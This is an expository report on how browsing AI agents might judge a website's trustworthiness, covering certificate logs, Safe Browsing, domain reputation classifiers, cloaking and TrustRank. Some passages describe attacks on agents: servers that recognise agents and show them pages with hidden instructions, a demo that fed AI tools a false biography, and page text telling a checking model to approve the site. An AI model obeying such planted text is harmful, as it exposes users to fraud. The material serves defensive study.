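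A more serious problem emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government, which issued a warning on December 2. The next day Chrome's security team announced that from March 15, 2027, the browser would reject certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key, a common type of signing key (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Hurst links this decision to the government's warning, and estimates from the logs that about 23 percent of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) also recommends that software requesting certificates ask for larger keys.

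If the weaknesses affect P-256, an attacker might be able to repeat the DigiNotar attack by forging an authority's signature, without breaking into anything. The logs might not expose the forged certificate. Under the 2013 protocol, logs sign their timestamps with either P-256 or RSA, another common type of key. Someone who could forge P-256 signatures could also forge timestamps from the logs that use P-256, so the certificate would never have to appear in a log.

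The planned replacement is the Merkle Tree Certificate, which combines a certificate with its log entry (Ristić, 2026, *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*). Let's Encrypt hopes to offer these certificates in early February 2027. They would use a new kind of signature from the standards that Anthropic and OpenAI say are unaffected.

### What an agent could learn from the logs

The logs were designed for domain owners, but anyone can read them. ctlogs.dev has first-seen and last-seen dates for 6.8 billion hostnames, and offers a server that agents could use to look up these dates. An agent could use this data in three ways.

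A name's first appearance in the logs shows that someone was using it by that date. In the case of the fake DeBank, an agent that searched for "debank" would probably have found that debank.com had a much longer history than debank.auction, which would have given it some reason to treat the .com address as the original. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies also launch new addresses and names can change hands. The first appearance also doesn't show how old the domain is, since a domain may exist for years before anyone requests a certificate for it.

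The issuance history is harder to use. A sudden switch to a different authority could mean that a domain has a new owner or that someone has obtained a certificate improperly, but sites also switch for ordinary reasons. Chrome's deadline will force many of them onto new intermediate certificates this winter. The number of certificates is also a poor sign of an established business, because a site needs more of them when each has a shorter lifetime. Let's Encrypt will cut its default lifetime from 90 to 64 days in February 2027, according to its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026). A site that now needs at least four certificates a year will then need about six, and one that chooses the six-day option will need at least 61.

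Alerts about look-alike names are more promising because phishers usually get a certificate before they send anyone to the site, so an alert can arrive before the attack starts. In 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a company that sells certificates, searched the logs for Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the name and found 15,270. From a sample of 1,000, Lynch estimated that about 97 percent were for phishing sites. But a famous and often imitated brand is the easiest case. A search for "apple" would also return certificates for orchards, and a search for any brand would miss the luxury refrigerator shop that Li and colleagues invented, because it didn't imitate anyone.

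Historical data also takes some effort to get, because operators divide their logs by period and close each part once its certificates have expired. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the closure of the 2025 parts of one log. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google would turn off its copies of old logs, which are now at the Internet Archive. Most agents would therefore have to rely on a search service, which would learn which sites their users visit. A browser company could avoid this by downloading the data in bulk and doing the lookups itself.

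### Detecting phishing from log data

A trained classifier can use more of the information in a certificate than a simple search for brand names. *Finding Phish in a Haystack* (2021) ran its best classifier on a full week of entries from Google's Xenon logs, set to flag one legitimate certificate in 10,000 by mistake. The classifier found 117 malicious certificates and produced 2,251 false alarms.

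The classifier raised about 19 false alarms for every correct detection, so only 5 percent of the flagged certificates were known to be malicious. Given the small error rate, this many false alarms implies that the classifier processed about 22.5 million certificates that week.

The true accuracy could be better or worse. The researchers had no complete list of malicious certificates, so some of the false alarms may have been phishing sites that nobody had reported, and we can't tell what share of all phishing sites the classifier caught with its 117 detections. Phishers may also have changed their habits in the five years since.

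Some attacks leave no trace in the logs. When an attacker breaks into an honest site, the site keeps its existing certificate, and the researchers concluded that a classifier that looks only at single certificates probably can't detect this. Wildcard certificates cause a similar problem. A certificate for \*.example.com is valid for paypal-login.example.com but doesn't contain that name. If a hosting service uses a wildcard certificate for all its customers, the logs contain no sign of any individual customer. Phishers regularly use such services, so this gap could be large.

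Attackers can read the logs too. In version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues warn that logs can reveal subdomains that would otherwise be hard to find, and that the names may indicate which software a server runs. That could help an attacker choose an honest site to break into, and the compromised site would still have its good score.

### Certifying the owner as well as the name

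Extended-validation certificates were an attempt to prove who runs a site. The certificate authority checks that a legally registered organization exists and that the applicant is acting for it, then puts the organization's name in the certificate. For years, browsers displayed this name next to the address, often in green.

A legal name is weak proof of identity. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Browsers then displayed the same name as they would for the payment company Stripe, which is registered in a different state. The certificate authority had followed its rules, because companies in different states can share a name.

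Most people also ignored the name. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved it from the address bar to a panel that users have to open. Chrome's security team explained that users did not seem to behave more cautiously when the name was missing.

This reason doesn't apply to agents, which can read the certificate on every visit. Carroll's objection still applies, so an agent would have to compare the company's registration number and place of registration, not just its name, with a trusted record. A missing certificate of this kind would mean little, because many large, honest companies don't use them. A scheme could reasonably count a matching certificate as evidence that the site belongs to the company, but not that the company treats its customers fairly.

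### Whether authorities should police content

Certificates would be better evidence of a site's honesty if authorities refused to issue them to malicious sites. Lynch's PayPal count led some people to argue that authorities should refuse. An authority sees a site's name before the site has any victims, and browsers would warn visitors away from a site without a certificate. Refusing a name like paypal-account-verify.com would require little judgment.

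Josh Aas of Let's Encrypt had argued against this in 2015. A certificate authority doesn't monitor a site's content continuously, so it is poorly placed to judge that content. A phisher can show an empty page during the check and put up the fake login form a minute later. Google and other companies already maintain lists of dangerous sites, which they can update at any time and browsers consult on each visit.Tying certificates to content also risks censorship, since a few authorities would in effect decide who can run a website.

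Shorter lifetimes weaken Aas's first argument a little. An authority that issues a new certificate every 64 days can recheck a site more often, and with six-day certificates it could do so nearly every week. Even six days is a long time for a phishing campaign, though, so the authority would still have to revoke certificates early. Browsers also need time to learn about a revocation. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a discussion started by Valsorda (2026), John Schanck explained that Mozilla's revocation system can't show a certificate's status until the merge delay of at least one of the certificate's logs has passed, which static logs have cut to about a minute.

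Revocation is as imprecise as a domain score when a reputable domain hosts hostile content, because a certificate covers whole hostnames. A list of dangerous pages could block only the hostile page.

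## Scoring a domain from its own record

Once an agent knows which domain it has reached, it can check that domain's history in two standard ways. A blocklist records addresses already found to be malicious. A reputation classifier uses features such as a domain's age and hosting to estimate how likely it is to be malicious, so it can also score domains that nobody has reported.

### How Google Safe Browsing works

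Google Safe Browsing is the blocklist built into Chrome, Safari and Firefox. According to Google's *Safe Browsing FAQs*, Google scans parts of its search index every day for sites that may be compromised, then opens them in a virtual machine to see whether the machine gets infected. It identifies phishing with statistical models. A malicious site goes on the list within minutes of detection, and the entry takes half an hour on average to appear outside Google. Owners who have cleaned up a site can request a review, and Google typically removes the entry within 24 hours if a new scan is clean.

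Chrome used to check addresses against a copy of the list on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) replaced this with a live check, because most unsafe sites now existed for less than ten minutes. To avoid sending Google every address a user visits, the browser sends only fragments of hashes. Google's *Real Time Mode* sets out the current procedure:

1. The browser splits the address into combinations of host and path. For shop.example.com/login/pay.html, these are the page itself, the /login/ directory and the home page, plus the same three paths under example.com.
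2. It hashes all six with SHA-256.
3. If any hash is in a stored file of likely-benign sites, the browser skips the live check and uses its local blocklist.
4. Otherwise, it sends the first four bytes of each hash to the server, unless it has a recent answer for them.
5. The server returns every full hash on the blocklist that starts with those bytes.
6. The browser looks for its own hashes among them. A match means the address is unsafe.

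Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, and many web addresses share each one, so Google can't be certain which page the user opened. Chrome also sends the request through a server run by Fastly, a separate company, which hides the user's IP address from Google.

The procedure returns "SAFE" for any address that isn't on the list, including one a phisher registered five minutes ago. A developer who converted that answer into a high trust score would give the newest phishing sites a high score. The shortcut in step 3 is also a weakness, because the browser checks a hostile page on a likely-benign host only against its local list, which may be out of date.

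In October 2026, Google added a milder warning for "suspicious" sites, which resemble known malicious sites but haven't been confirmed as malicious. It appears only for users of Enhanced Protection, an optional mode that more than a billion people had turned on by 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, notes that Google didn't publish the thresholds, the deceptive patterns it looks for or a way for site owners to contest a verdict. Google also says these users are ten times better protected than others, but Hesse (2026), in *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug*, points out that this figure compares warnings shown, not attacks stopped.

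### How much blocklists miss

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites and takes 4.5 days on average to do so. These figures come from *7 Days Later*, in which Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) collected 286,237 phishing addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that pools reports. They revisited the addresses every 30 minutes and compared them with a downloaded copy of the Safe Browsing list, which contained 18.4 percent of them. The best of seven other blocklists contained less than 6 percent.

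The average delay of 4.5 days is misleading on its own because a few very late entries raise it. The median was 5.8 hours, but even this number is doubtful because the paper's medians for the two groups that make up the total are both lower, at 5.7 hours for addresses that redirect visitors and 4.9 hours for the rest. According to the paper's abstract, 84 percent of phishing sites had disappeared before Safe Browsing detected them. A passage in the body suggests instead that 84 percent had disappeared within 4.5 days, which is easier to reconcile with a median delay of a few hours.

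The 18.4 percent figure is more reliable, but it probably understates the protection Chrome users had. Lee and colleagues tested the downloadable list, not Chrome's live check or the page analysis in Enhanced Protection. They also counted addresses rather than victims. The listed sites had more time to attract visitors, with a median life of 7.9 hours compared with 2.7 hours for the others.

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured when the victims arrive. Many phishing pages load images from the company they imitate, which means the company can see the visits in its own server records. The researchers used a year of these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, from a large financial company. They also knew which visitors' accounts an attacker later entered or used for fraud. The average attack on these victims went as follows, counting from the moment when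 a phishing feed first listed the page:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | First victim visits |
| 0 | A feed lists the page, and 63% of the victims have already visited |
| 1 h after | Browser warnings have cut the attack's relative success to 72% of its earlier level |
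| 2 h after | Relative success is down to 44% |
| 7 h after | Relative success is below 10% |
| 12 h 26 min after | Last victim visits |

Warnings worked well once they appeared, but most victims had already visited the page by then. If every browser had blocked the page the moment a feed listed it, 63 percent of the victims would still have lost their details. Chrome's live check removes the wait for the next list update, which averaged 15 to 30 minutes under the old system. It can't shorten the nearly nine hours before anyone detects the page, so finding phishing pages faster would help more than distributing the list faster.

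These figures are old and cover one brand, and some attacks lasted much longer than average. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 percent of victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months.

Phishing emails bring most victims within hours, but an agent might find a fake shop through a search engine at any time. If agents visited a fake shop at a steady rate for 30 days, a blocklist that caught it after 4.5 days would still prevent 85 percent of the visits. Whether the blocklist ever included such sites would matter more than how quickly it added them.

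### Predicting abuse from a domain's features

Reputation classifiers are meant to flag malicious domains before anyone reports them. Three well-known systems used records from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into servers' IP addresses.

Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2010) built Notos on the observation that attackers reuse servers. It lowers a new domain's score if the domain points to an IP address that has hosted malware. EXPOSURE, by Bilge, Kirda and colleagues (2011), examines the pattern of requests for a domain, since a sudden burst followed by silence is typical of a short attack. Both systems need some traffic before they can score a domain. PREDATOR, by Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), predicts at registration whether a domain will be malicious. Spammers often register many similar names at once through the same company, so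 the other domains registered at the same time help with the prediction.

| System | Features | Source of the "malicious" labels | Malicious domains detected | Honest domains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notos | 41, on IP addresses, related names and links to known malware | Blocklists and malware samples | 96.8% | 0.38% |
| EXPOSURE | 15, on request timing, DNS answers, how long computers may store them, and the name itself | Blocklists and malware analysis | 98.5% | 0.9% |
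| PREDATOR | 22, on the name and registrar, earlier registrations, and domains registered in the same batch | Spam blocklists | 70% | 0.35% |

These rates come from different data, so they don't show that EXPOSURE was the best. They also depend on the labels. A malicious domain that never reached a blocklist or a malware laboratory couldn't count as a missed detection. Notos and EXPOSURE took most of their honest examples from popular sites, so their false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often they would wrongly flag small, honest sites, which are the ones an agent would most need help with.

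Some of the features have also lost much of their value. Lee and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the IP addresses behind phishing sites belonged to content delivery networks and similar services, such as Cloudflare. These services handle traffic for both legitimate and malicious sites, so sharing infrastructure with a malicious site is now weak evidence against a domain. More than half of the phishing sites' DNS settings let computers store an answer for less than five minutes. EXPOSURE counted short storage times as a warning sign, but content delivery networks use them for legitimate sites too.

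Registration data may have remained more reliable. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found that half of the domains that phishers had registered themselves reached a blocklist within 16.3 days of registration. An agent that refused every domain younger than 17 days would have avoided those domains until they were listed, but it would also have refused every honest new site. The average was 206 days, so a substantial minority of the domains would have passed the age test before they were listed. Attackers may have waited for part of that time before using the domains, since the delay was measured from registration rather than from the first attack.

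Faster registration data would help catch the shortest-lived domains. Many registries share a list of their domains only once a day. *DarkDNS* (2024) estimated that these daily lists miss at least 1 percent of newly registered domains, because the domains disappear before the next list comes out. Many of the missing domains are probably malicious, so the paper recommends that registries share changes as they happen. It also cites very different estimates of how many new domains are bad. The content delivery company Akamai classed 20 percent as malicious, while the security company Palo Alto Networks put 70 percent in a broader group that included suspicious and adult sites.

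### Buying or borrowing a good record

An attacker who knows that a scheme rewards age and a clean history can get both, most simply by registering a domain and waiting. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds' software updates in 2020 controlled their malware through a domain registered in 2018. A scheme can make waiting less useful by measuring how long a domain has had real visitors and content, instead of how long ago someone registered it. The attacker would then have to run a plausible site while waiting.

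An attacker can also take over an expired domain with an established history. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) searched six years of data and found 27,758 domains on public blocklists that had expired before someone re-registered them for malicious use. If a domain lapses completely, its official creation date resets, but its incoming links and its first appearance in the certificate logs remain. If a buyer gets it at auction before it is deleted, the creation date may survive too.

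The remedy is to detect the change of owner and discard the old record. Lever and colleagues built an algorithm, Alembic, that flags possible changes of ownership from DNS data alone. A trust scheme could use it by treating a flagged domain as new. Honest companies also sell domains and move to new hosts, so the scheme would need a way for them to recover their scores.

An attacker can spend even less by breaking into an honest site, whose owner has already paid for the domain and built up its record. Google's *Safe Browsing site status* reports that Google finds thousands of unsafe sites each day, many of which are legitimate sites that have been compromised. Classifiers based on registration data can't detect these break-ins, because the registration doesn't change.

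Once someone has found an attack, a classifier can work out whether its domain was compromised or maliciously registered. COMAR, built by Maroofi, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), separated the two with 97 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. A scheme could then block a maliciously registered domain permanently, but block only the affected pages of a compromised site and restore its score after a clean scan. COMAR doesn't help find compromised sites, so agents would still be exposed until somebody reported them.

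A phishing page on a shared domain can benefit from the good record of the domain's legitimate pages. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) checked four blocklists every ten minutes and found that they listed a smaller share of phishing pages on free website builders than of those on the phishers' own domains, and took longer to list them. Scoring each customer's subdomain separately wouldn't solve this everywhere. Some phishers collect passwords through Google Forms, where all forms share the same host, so a blocklist would need an entry for the individual form.

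Attackers can fake popularity too. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2019) tested the rankings that researchers and security companies used as lists of safe sites. They got a domain into Alexa's list of the top million sites with a single faked page request. In response, they built Tranco, which originally combined four lists over 30 days. In its standard version, a site gets 1/r points for each day it holds rank r on a list, and Tranco ranks sites by their total points.

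If an attacker pushes a site to rank 10,000 on one list for one day, the site scores 1/10,000 of a point. A site that held rank r on all four lists for all 30 days would score 120/r, so the attacker's site scores the same as one with a steady rank of 1.2 million. The trick that worked on Alexa would therefore leave the site outside Tranco's top million. The attacker could still succeed by faking traffic for weeks to raise the site's rank on several lists, and Tranco offers no protection against a popular site that someone has hacked.

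### Showing scanners a different page

All these records depend on someone having seen what the site does, which cloaking can prevent. A cloaking server might check the visitor's IP address, country, browser or mouse movements, and send a harmless page to anything that looks like a scanner. Google lists cloaking among the main difficulties for Safe Browsing.

*PhishFarm* (2019) tested how well blocklists work by reporting 2,380 harmless imitation phishing sites to ten anti-phishing organizations. Each site used one of six cloaking filters copied from real phishing kits. Simple cloaking made a site over 55 percent less likely to be blocked. A follow-up, *PhishTime* (2020), found that some sites escaped the blocklists entirely by showing the phishing page only after a visitor behaved like a person.

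Some phishing sites still block automated browsers. Zhang, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *TraceScope*, checked 71 live addresses from real phishing emails. Eighteen would not load in a standard automated browser but worked normally for people. Some browsing agents use the same kind of automation, so these sites might block them too, which would protect the agents by accident.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how an attacker could show a malicious page only to agents. Copies of the same agent have nearly identical browser settings, automation software and network addresses, so a server can recognize them and send them a page that looks the same as the ordinary one but contains hidden instructions. The security company SPLX demonstrated a simpler version in October 2025. Its test site identified AI tools only by the name each visiting program gave, and served them a false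 biography of an invented designer, which they repeated as fact.

Both were demonstrations on the researchers' own pages, and neither measured how many real sites treat agents this way. But the method takes little effort, and it undermines every score based on scanning because the scanner may have checked a page that the agent never sees.

Pages can also change between a scan and a visit. Lee and colleagues found that phishing sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for sites that changed once. They concluded that changes help sites evade detection, but their data can't show this, because only sites that were already long-lived could be recorded changing that often. The crawler visited every 30 minutes, so it needed about 50 hours to see 100 changes.

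### Checking the page that the agent received

The most direct way to counter cloaking is to examine the copy of the page the agent received. Chrome's Enhanced Protection already does something similar for people. In 2025 it began looking for scams with a small model on the user's device, and in October 2026 Google moved this analysis to its servers, as Rijo reports. The browser has to send the content it received, because the site could give Google's server a clean page if the server fetched the address again. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, calls the new protection more intrusive for this reason. An agent's pages may include the user's email or bank account.

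This kind of check can also improve the shared blocklist. When Google discovers a dangerous site through Enhanced Protection, it adds the site to the lists that protect other users.

A second option is to send a scanner that behaves like a victim. TraceScope has one AI agent open the suspicious page in an isolated browser, using an invented name, password and payment card. It clicks through the page and solves puzzles meant to keep scanners out. A second agent examines a recording of the visit against a checklist, without touching the live site. On 241 phishing pages and 467 legitimate ones, TraceScope caught 78 percent of the phishing pages, and 94 percent of the pages it flagged were phishing.

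Those figures imply about 12 false alarms on the 467 honest pages. That rate, 2.6 percent, is about seven times PREDATOR's and far too high for checking every page an agent opens. TraceScope is also too slow for that, and Zhang and colleagues intend it for addresses that a user or a faster filter has already flagged. A scanner that imitates a human victim could also miss pages meant only for agents. To catch them, it would have to look like the agent it protects.

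An agent's own model can be good at recognizing scam sites when asked to check for them. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product or booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents paid or handed over data on 11 to 35 percent of the sites. When the researchers instead asked the same models whether each site was a scam, the models recognized 88 to 100 percent of the scams and wrongly flagged at most 9 percent of 53 legitimate sites. The agents seem to have failed more because they were concentrating on the task than because they could not recognize scams.

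A separate check before each payment could therefore stop many scams that blocklists have not yet found. It would probably do worse in practice than in this test, where every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step. The researchers had to add that sign to about half of the scam sites, because a fake shop on the real web may look normal until the goods fail to arrive. A one-sentence warning about scams also made the agents less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites.

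The check would also read text written by the attacker, which could include a hidden instruction to approve the page. A blocklist or a registration date isn't vulnerable to this, because neither depends on a model reading the page. An agent could use both kinds of evidence and refuse to pay if either the domain's record or the page gave it reason to.

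## Passing trust along links between sites: TrustRank

A site with little record of its own may still have links from sites that people trust, and TrustRank turns such links into a score. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, designed it to help search engines deal with web spam, meaning pages built to rank higher than they deserve. Web spam differs from fraud and prompt injection, so evidence that TrustRank works against spam applies only partly to browsing agents.

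### PageRank and the premise of TrustRank

TrustRank is a modified version of PageRank, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. The PageRank score r(p) of a page p is:

r(p) = α × (sum of r(q)/ω(q)) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p. Each q divides its score equally among the ω(q) pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web, and α is a decay factor, usually 0.85. The last term gives every page the same small minimum score, even if no page links to it.

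PageRank uses no information about which pages are honest. TrustRank starts from pages that a person has checked and assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi and colleagues argue that spam pages exist to mislead search engines and offer nothing to readers, so people who write good pages have little reason to link to them. Spammers often link to good pages, however, so a site gains trust from the links it receives but not from the links it gives.

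### How TrustRank computes a score

The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Find candidates for the seed set.** TrustRank runs PageRank with every link reversed. A page does well in this inverse PageRank if it links to many pages that themselves link to many pages, so trust that starts there will reach much of the web.
2. **Review them.** A person inspects the top candidates and keeps only the good ones.
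3. **Set the starting scores.** The list d has one entry for each page. If there are n good seeds, each has an entry of 1/n, and every other page has 0.
4. **Spread the trust.** Starting with t = d, the computer repeats the calculation t = αTt + (1 − α)d, usually 20 times.

Here t is the list of trust scores, and T is a table of the links. The entry in row p and column q of T is 1/ω(q) if page q links to page p, and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying T by t therefore gives the trust each page receives when every page splits its trust among the pages it links to. Multiplying by α then reduces the result by 15 percent at each step. The term (1 − α)d adds trust to the seeds in every round, replacing the minimum score that PageRank gives to every page.

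TrustRank splits a page's score among its links, based on the idea that people choose links more carefully when they include only a few. A page with a score of 0.1 passes 0.0085 along each link if it has ten links, but only 0.000085 if it has 1,000. TrustRank also dampens the score with each step from the seeds, because each extra step makes it less certain that a page is good.

### A web of seven pages

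Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the method with a web of seven pages. Pages 1 to 4 are good, and pages 5 to 7 are bad. The only link from a good page to a bad one goes from page 4 to page 5.

"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" begins with a simpler scheme that has no splitting or dampening. A person checks pages 1, 3 and 6, and gives the two good ones a score of 1 and the bad one a score of 0. Any other page gets 1 if it can be reached from one of the two good pages within a set number of links, and ½ if not.

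With a limit of two steps, trust reaches pages 2 and 4, and every good page scores higher than every bad one. If the limit is raised to three, trust also passes from page 4 to bad page 5, which gets the same full score as the good pages.

The full algorithm chooses different seeds. Inverse PageRank puts pages 2, 4 and 5 at the top, the reviewer rejects page 5, and pages 2 and 4 start with ½ each. In the first round, page 4 passes 0.85 × ½ = 0.425 along its only link, so for a moment page 5 has the highest score of all. The scores after 20 rounds are in the last column:

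| Page | Links to | Limit of two steps | Limit of three steps | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (good) | 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 (good) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 4 (good) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 (bad) | 6, 7 | ½ | 1 | 0.13 |
| 6 (bad) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 7 (bad) | none | ½ | ½ | 0.05 |

Two of the scores are clearly wrong. Page 5 still scores higher than good page 3, so an agent couldn't set a threshold that admits page 3 and excludes page 5. Page 1 scores 0 because no other page links to it, which is usually also true of an honest shop's site in its first week.

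### The test on 31 million sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues then ran TrustRank on all the pages that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped these several billion pages into 31 million sites and scored each site as a whole.

Choosing the seeds took a lot of manual work. Many sites at the top of the inverse PageRank list were spam, partly because spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalogue of links. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites, dropped those that no major web directory listed, and inspected the 1,250 highest-ranked of the remaining 7,900. They kept 178 as seeds, each run by an identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company.

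To measure the results, they sorted the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5 percent of the total PageRank. The top group had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and classified them by hand, finding 613 good sites and 135 spam sites. They then sorted the sites by TrustRank and divided them into 20 groups of the same sizes as the PageRank groups.

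The top five TrustRank groups contained almost no spam, whereas spam made up nearly 20 percent of the second PageRank group and 50 percent of the ninth and tenth. A high TrustRank score was therefore good evidence that a site was not spam.

A low score was much less informative. If an agent had accepted only sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86 percent of the sites it accepted from the sample would have been good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample. It would have rejected 45 percent of the good sites. On the simplest reading of those rates, I calculate that it would still have accepted about 40 percent of the spam.

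These rates come from a sample weighted towards popular sites. In the full crawl, 43 percent of sites had no incoming links, so they scored 0 whether they were good or bad.

The test has other limits. One of the researchers classified all the sites, after watching professional spam reviewers at work. The sample also left out 22 sites that hosted many people's personal pages, because they were neither good nor bad as a whole. Shared domains like these also cause trouble for blocklists.

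### Link farms

A link farm is a group of pages that someone creates to raise the score of one page or of the whole group. Link farms can raise PageRank scores because every new page brings its own minimum score. Baeza-Yates, Castillo and López analyze this in AIRWeb's *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005). If an attacker creates M pages that link only to a target page, the target's score is (1 − α)/N × (1 + αM), where (1 − α)/N is the minimum score. With 10,000 such pages and α = 0.85, the target's score is 8,501 times the minimum.

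Pages in a group can also raise their combined score by linking only to one another, since their score then doesn't flow out to the rest of the web. Baeza-Yates and colleagues show that the total can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α), or about 6.7. Groups that are already popular gain less. If a tenth of the links elsewhere on the web, weighted by PageRank, already point to the group, the factor is about 4.3.

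TrustRank gives pages outside the seed set no minimum score, so ten thousand fake pages that link only to one another all score zero. To raise their scores, the attacker needs an attack edge, which is a link from an honest site to one of the attacker's.

A farm can still make an attack edge more valuable. Suppose the edge brings an amount of trust a to the attacker's main site, which links only to a helper site that links straight back. The main site's score x is then a + α²x, so x is about 3.6a. An honest site with the same incoming link, but whose outgoing links never lead back to it, would score only a. Adding more helpers doesn't raise the 3.6, because they would share the same trust. To raise the score further, the attacker has to earn or buy more links from honest sites.

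### How often good sites link to bad ones

Gan and Suel, in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure*, examined the links between 239,272 Swiss hosts crawled in 2005. Many spam sites linked only to other spam sites, but almost no honest sites linked only to spam. This supports a weaker claim than TrustRank's premise, since an honest site can have one bad link among fifty good ones, and that one link is enough to pass on trust. Gan and Suel also labeled the sites with their own classifier, which made mistakes.

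Bad links get onto good sites in several ways, such as through message boards without moderators, where anyone can post a link. In 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN Search introduced a label called nofollow, which marks a link as one the site doesn't vouch for. A scheme can ignore links with this label, but only if site owners apply it. According to a paper in the AIRWeb proceedings, many bloggers did not intend to use it, and even Yahoo's own search blog hadn't.

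Splitting a site's score among the sites it links to limits the damage on the largest platforms, such as GitHub, where the attacker behind the fake Python library posted links. If GitHub links to a million other sites, each receives less than a millionth of its score. A small museum that links to 20 sites passes over 4 percent of its score to each, so an attacker may gain more by posting a link in the museum's unmoderated guestbook.

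Site owners place advertisements and paid links because they are paid to, not because they judge the linked site to be good. The TrustRank sample contained 13 sites that had no useful content and were targets of banner advertisements. Gyöngyi and colleagues attribute these sites' high PageRank entirely to automatic links.

A honey pot is a site that offers something useful, such as a copy of some Unix documentation, and also contains hidden links to spam pages. People link to the site for the documentation, and trust flows through the hidden links to the spam. The fraud sites that give coding agents real help before exploiting them could collect links in the same way. They wouldn't need hidden links, because the site that earns the good score is the same one that exploits the agent.

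Even a link made in good faith may have little to do with safety. People usually link to a page because it is relevant or interesting, and a security blog may link to a malicious page as a warning. Someone who recommends a page has normally seen only what a browser displays, so they wouldn't notice hidden text or cloaking.

### Choosing seeds by topic

TrustRank favours topics with many seeds. If 90 seeds are about sport and ten about image processing, the final score is 90 percent sport trust and 10 percent image-processing trust. A spammer who fools a sports site may then outrank an honest site about image processing. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison proposed computing a separate score for each topic and adding the scores, so that each topic counts equally.

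They tested this in 2006 on about 350,000 Swiss sites, of which a search engine had labelled 3,589 as spam. The seeds were 20,005 sites from a directory with 20 topics. As in the original test, they divided the sites into 20 groups and counted the spam in the top ten:

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten groups |
|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with finer topics and better seeds | 33 |

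The choice of topics seems to have mattered, because dividing the seeds at random left 55 spam sites on average. But the improvement was confined to the top of the ranking, as the average spam site fell by about 1.3 groups under both TrustRank and Topical TrustRank. Wu and colleagues point out that giving small topics more weight helps spammers who target those topics.

Using more seeds also creates problems. The Swiss directory listed 95 of the labelled spam sites, so some of the seeds were bad, and nobody could check 20,005 sites by hand as carefully as 178. In a second test on 65 million pages from around the world, trust from 194,000 seed pages still didn't reach about 80 percent of the pages.

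### Spreading distrust from known bad sites

The same calculation can spread distrust if the seeds are known bad sites and the links are followed backwards, from a bad site to the sites that link to it. The premise is again that good sites seldom link to bad ones, so a site that does is suspect. According to Gan and Suel, people believed some search engines used a method like this.

In a 2006 test on 18.5 million pages from the .uk domain, spreading distrust from 40 spam pages found spam better than picking the pages with the lowest TrustRank. The spam it found also had over six times the average PageRank, so it was more likely to appear in search results. However, the test counted a page as spam only if its address contained a term such as "viagra" or "casino". The comparison also favored distrust, since a low TrustRank often means only that a page is far from the trusted seed pages.

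For browsing agents, distrust would work best against attackers who link their sites together. If a scheme separately scored the GitHub account that linked to the ten fake Python sites, one confirmed fraud could lower the account's score, and a second rule could then pass distrust forwards to the other nine sites. If the scheme scored GitHub as a whole, millions of honest developers would share the distrust. An attacker could also lower a competitor's score by posting links to known phishing sites in the competitor's comment section.

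### Link graphs of today's web

Anyone can now build a link graph larger than AltaVista's from Common Crawl's archive. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) uses the archive to build monthly graphs, each with 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links. It also includes 662,575 domains that other sources had labelled as reliable or unreliable. About 98 percent came from phishing datasets, and the rest from lists of malware, misinformation and sources rated by Wikipedia editors.

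They trained models to predict the labels. For December 2024, always giving the same answer would have been right 53 percent of the time. A model that used only links was right 68.9 percent of the time, and one that used links and page text was right 83.6 percent of the time. Averaging three months of data raised this to 85 percent. GPT-5-mini was right 52.8 percent of the time when given only the domain's name, and adding web search raised that only to 54.4 percent.

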